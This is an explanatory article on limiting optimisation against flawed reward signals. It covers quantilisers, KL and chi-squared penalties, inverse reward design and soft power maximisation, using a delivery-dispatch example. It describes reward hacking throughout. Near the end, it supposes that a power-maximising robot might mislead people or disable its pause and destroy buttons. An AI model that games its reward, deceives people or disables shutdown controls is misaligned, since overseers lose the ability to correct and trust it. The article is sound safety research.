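Mild selection improves on the dispatchers, mostly by avoiding the option of doing nothing. Stronger selection keeps raising the learned score but lowers the true value. *explained simply quantilizers* describes the chance of such an agent doing something extreme as minuscule, but the chance depends on *q* and the base distribution. At *q* = 0.02, this agent always does something harmful.

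The guarantee concerns hidden cost, meaning harm that the learned score leaves out. Write *p*(*a*) for the base probability of action *a*, and *c*(*a*) for its hidden cost, which must be zero or more. A quantiliser never picks an action with probability greater than *p*(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying by the costs and adding up gives

expected cost = Σ P(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

So the expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, however wrong the scores are. In the delivery example, the five plans have hidden costs (*u* − *v*) of 0, 0, 1, 19 and 70, and the dispatchers' average is 0.71. With *q* = 0.3, the average can't exceed 2.37, and here it equals that limit. With *q* = 0.1, the limit is 7.1 and the actual average is 5.1.

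*when to use quantilization* explains two further results from Taylor's paper. The first is that if designers know only the average hidden cost of the base distribution, a strategy can have a better worst-case guarantee than the quantiliser only if it multiplies the base probabilities by less. For example, dispatchers choose night shifts 28% of the time, so an agent that always chooses them makes them about 3.6 times as likely. If all the hidden cost lay in night shifts, the agent's average cost would be about 3.6 times the dispatchers'. The second result is that the quantiliser achieves the highest average score of all strategies that make no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does.

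The post notes that an agent can lose this protection even if it subtracts points for unusual actions, because it may still settle on one action. This matters little when the agent has only five plans to choose from. But if it writes out detailed plans, each exact plan might have a base probability of one in a trillion, and always choosing the same one would make that plan a trillion times as likely.

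Designers can approximate a quantiliser by sampling *n* plans from the base distribution and taking the one with the highest score. The gold-score experiments used this method, called best-of-*n* sampling. A plan *a* can be chosen only if it is sampled, which happens with probability at most *n* × *p*(*a*), so the expected hidden cost is at most *n* times the base cost. This bound may be useful when *n* is 10, but when *n* is 60,000 it allows an expected hidden cost 60,000 times the base cost.

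### What the guarantee needs from ordinary behaviour

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. *when to use quantilization* offers the intuition that people may omit some failures from a reward function but are unlikely to omit mistakes they often make themselves. If dispatchers regularly made mistakes that the score ignored, the base cost would be high, and therefore so would the limit.

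Rare disasters are harder to check for. Road closures account for 0.07 of the dispatchers' average hidden cost of 0.71, but they happen only once in 1,000 decisions. If the dispatchers chose one plan a day, a year of records would probably contain no closures, so a base cost estimated from those records would be too low.

The base distribution must also stay the same when the agent starts selecting from it. In a comment on the post, a reader compares quantilisation to hiring a teacher at random from those whose pupils score above some threshold. This works if only a limited amount of measured performance is fake. If all the teachers know about the threshold and teach to the test, the old records no longer describe the people the school is choosing from. Similarly, drivers might start marking parcels early once they learn that the agent favours plans with few late parcels.

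The protection weakens when an agent quantilises each decision separately. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row, each with a 1% chance under the base distribution. With *q* = 0.1 at every step, each chance can rise to 10%, so the probability of the whole sequence can rise from 1 in 10²⁰ to 1 in 10¹⁰, a factor of ten billion. If the agent instead quantilised over complete ten-step plans, the sequence could become at most ten times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for choosing a whole policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), where the hidden cost is an unknown penalty in the reward, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

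The guarantee covers hidden harm but not hidden benefits. If night shifts are worth keeping only for their score, while better routes have a hidden benefit of 100 because they let ambulances through, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.3 never chooses better routes and loses that benefit entirely. The dispatchers would have obtained it 40% of the time. *when to use quantilization* therefore finds that different assumptions favour different strategies:

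- If hidden effects can be very harmful but never beneficial, quantilising gives the best guarantee, although the best *q* may be 1, which means copying the base distribution.
- If hidden harm has a known limit and hidden benefits don't, maximising the score can be reasonable.
- If both harm and benefit are unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

According to the post, the last case is the most realistic for a fully general, autonomous agent, because ordinary-looking actions can have complicated long-term effects. The post leaves open whether any important task fits Taylor's assumptions. For such a task, doing modestly better than people would have to be enough, and the score would have to rise steeply enough to justify departing from what people do.

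### Staying close to a base model

Developers of language models use a related restraint during reinforcement learning. They take the model as it was before this stage of training and subtract a penalty for moving away from it, usually in proportion to the KL divergence. The trained model then maximises

average *u* − τ × KL

where τ is the weight of the penalty. Marklund and colleagues prove that this problem has exactly one solution, in which the probability of each action is proportional to

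*p*(*a*) × e^(*u*(*a*)/τ)

With the dispatchers as the base, the delivery agent's results depend on τ as follows.

| Weight τ | Average true value | Chance of closing the roads |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (imitates the dispatchers) | 2.75 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 2.98 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.4% |
| 1 | −7.10 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | −23.2 | 27% |

The pattern resembles the quantiliser's, but this penalty puts no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become. The penalty for always taking one action is only τ × ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the action's base probability. That is 6.9τ for closing the roads and 20.7τ for an action with a base probability of one in a billion, and a large enough error in the score can outweigh it. If the learned score for closing the roads were 100 instead of 10, an agent with τ = 7 would close them 99.9% of the time. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.3 would still do so 0.3% of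 the time, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

Kwa and colleagues prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty completely ineffective. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³, so only one answer in 10¹⁸ has an error above a million. If the model gives such answers one time in 1,000, its average learned score rises by more than 1,000 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.03. When the errors are independent of true value, the answers are no better on average than before. A model could raise its score without limit, while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by going further into the tail. Normally distributed errors don't allow this, because the KL penalty for reaching an error of size *x* grows roughly with *x*² and soon exceeds the gain in score.

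This theorem shows what can happen, and Kwa and colleagues' own measurements of reward models were consistent with thin-tailed errors. A more ordinary reason for caution is that adding a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments affected the gold score much as stopping training early did. The penalty restrained the model but did not improve the gold score for the same distance from the original model.

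The chi-squared divergence is a stricter measure of distance from the base:

χ² = Σ *p*(*a*) × (P(*a*)/*p*(*a*) − 1)²

Because it squares the ratio of new to old probability, it grows very quickly when a rare action becomes common. In the heavy-tailed example, where the KL divergence was 0.03, the chi-squared divergence is about 10¹². It also limits the damage from errors. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the average error can rise above its base level by at most

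σ × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors under the base distribution. If the learned score rises by more than this amount, the true value must have risen too. The limit does require σ to be finite, which rules out the very heaviest tails.

Each extra point of score multiplies an action's probability relative to the others under a KL penalty, but adds a fixed multiple of the action's base probability under a chi-squared penalty. With the best chi-squared weight, the delivery agent achieves an average true value of about 3.6, compared with about 3.0 with the best KL weight. If closing the roads scored 100, a chi-squared penalty with a weight of 2 would keep the chance of closing them to about 2.5%.

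*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes this kind of penalty. It defines reward hacking as a case where a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. The penalty compares how often the optimised policy and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there, instead of comparing only their choices within a situation. A small change in those choices can have large consequences, as when a driver turns the wheel slightly on a mountain road. In four settings, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty. A developer would still have to choose the penalty's weight without seeing the true reward.

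### Finding the right amount of pressure

In both delivery tables, a little optimisation helped and a lot did harm. Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their Theorem 3 covers a restrained agent, unlike Theorems 1 and 2, which assume a fully capable one. It shows that however little information the designers can supply, some proxy with no more than that amount, combined with a KL penalty of some strength, does better than the best policy chosen with no information. The theorem requires only that the policies in the base differ in true value at least some of the time.

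The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward multiplied by a small number, plus independent random noise. When the agent goes from no optimisation to a very small amount, true value initially improves at a rate proportional to how much it varies among the base policies, so the rate is positive. The noise doesn't cancel this improvement, because it is unrelated to true value.

For any given proxy, the corresponding rate is the covariance of *u* and *v* under the base distribution. In the delivery example it is about 3.0, so gentle optimisation helps. If the dispatchers closed the roads 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, and did nothing correspondingly less often, the learned score would be the same but the covariance would be about −0.8. Even the gentlest optimisation under a KL penalty would then make things worse.

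Theorem 3 proves that a helpful proxy and a suitable penalty exist. It doesn't show how to find the right penalty, or that a company's own reward model is such a proxy. The improvement could also be tiny. Marklund and colleagues point out that constraining an agent limits the value it can produce, and they call for methods that reduce the risk without this loss.

Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, because they can't tell how heavy-tailed the errors are. Measuring the errors would mean comparing the proxy with the true goal, which nobody can write down as a formula. Maier and colleagues add that nobody knows the point at which people would lose control of a capable system either, so developers might pass both points before noticing either one.

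They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it can't optimise past a certain point. Both are hard to do because, as they also argue, nobody can locate that point. A smaller model is not automatically safer either, since the language model's size made almost no difference to where the gold score peaked in the 2022 experiments.

A quantiliser partly avoids this problem because its guarantee doesn't depend on finding the peak. If the delivery company knew that the dispatchers' hidden cost averaged at most 0.71, it could subtract 0.71/*q* from the average learned score for each *q* and choose the *q* with the highest result, which would be 0.7, with a guaranteed true value of 3.93. The company would need to know how much harm ordinary practice does on average, but not which plans cause it. The argument from unknown tails is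 more convincing when developers have only a proxy score and a training curve.

### Doubt about the objective

An agent can also hold back because it is unsure what its designers want. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats a hand-written reward as evidence about the intended objective rather than as the objective itself. The designers wrote the reward with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence elsewhere. For example, a robot's designers might write a reward for crossing grass and dirt without thinking of lava. If the robot later meets lava, many objectives fit the reward but give lava different values, so a cautious robot goes around it.

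The same reasoning would help the delivery agent, because the raters' judgements don't establish whether the penalty for closing the roads should be 0 points or 70. If the agent judged each plan by its worst plausible score, it would score the closure at −60 and choose night shifts, however unlikely it considered the 70-point penalty.

As with Petersen's pool of candidate functions, this works only if some candidate takes traffic into account. Caution can also rule out good plans. If nobody had rated parcel lockers, their worst plausible score might be so low that the agent would never try them. Asking people about unfamiliar plans would reduce this loss. Marklund and colleagues similarly recommend that agents keep learning what people want while working, partly by asking about outcomes the agents are unsure of.

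### Softly maximising human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an agent that increases people's ability to achieve whatever they might want, instead of estimating what they want. For each possible goal, the agent estimates the probability that a person could achieve it, given the person's knowledge, habits and mistakes. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm to get the person's power in bits. Someone who can reliably choose between two outcomes has 1 bit of power. The formula for combining people's power favours equality, so taking away one person's last choice between two options can't be justified by giving more options to someone who already has at least two.

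Closing the roads would stop many people from getting where they might want to go, so this agent would have a reason to avoid it even without a learned score for traffic. Heitzig and Potham still expect their measure to leave out some aspects of power, and they worry that a strict maximiser would drive those aspects to very bad levels. The agent therefore chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but doesn't always choose the best. In their test, if one action had an expected long-term value of −1 and another −2, the agent would choose the better one 32 times as often.

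The test was a small grid world in which a locked door kept a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing what the goal was. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a simple case. However, the test didn't include a strict maximiser for comparison, so it provides no evidence that softness made the robot safer. How well this kind of softness works also depends on how many actions are available. If there were one good action and 1,000 bad ones, each 32 times less likely than the good one, the agent would do something bad about 97% of the time. A quantiliser is partly protected against this, because its base distribution can make the bad actions rare.

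Heitzig and Potham's analysis predicts both cautious and worrying behaviour. In one simple model where people make mistakes 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before obeying a command. But a robot might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if that increased people's total power. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually disable only the destroy button, but it might disable both if it considered itself very helpful.

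### Which errors get past each method

An impact measure can rule out disasters that already occur in ordinary practice, while a quantiliser can make low-impact cheating rare. The two methods also require designers to know different things.

| Method | What designers must supply | Errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ceiling | A measure of impact and a ceiling | Low-impact cheats, and harm the measure omits |
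| Satisficing | A target score and a rule for choosing among acceptable plans | Any overrated plan that meets the target |
| Quantiliser | A base distribution with little hidden harm, and a fraction *q* | Common bad habits, and rare disasters up to 1/*q* times as often |
| KL penalty | A base policy and a weight | Rare plans with very large errors in their scores |
| Chi-squared penalty | A base policy and a weight | Common bad habits, and some rare disasters |
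| Worst-case caution | A set of possible objectives | Harm that none of those objectives counts |
| Soft maximisation of human power | A model of the world and of people's possible goals | Harm that the measure of power omits, and occasional bad choices |

Suppose early marking accounts for 1% of the dispatchers' decisions, and they do nothing 29% of the time instead of 30%. An agent that maximises *u* under an impact ceiling of 2 always chooses early marking, which has a true value of −4. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.3 and no ceiling chooses it about 3% of the time, and its average true value is about 3.5. The quantiliser does worse than night shifts mostly because it sometimes cancels orders or closes the roads, which the ceiling would have excluded.

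Designers can combine the two methods by removing every plan above the ceiling and then quantilising over the rest. With the same ceiling and the same *q*, the average true value rises to about 4.7, close to the 5 points that night shifts would give. But if early marking already made up 30% of the dispatchers' decisions, and they never chose to do nothing, the combined agent would choose early marking every time. The ceiling would not remove the plan because its impact is low, and quantilising would not make this high-scoring plan rare because dispatchers already choose it often.
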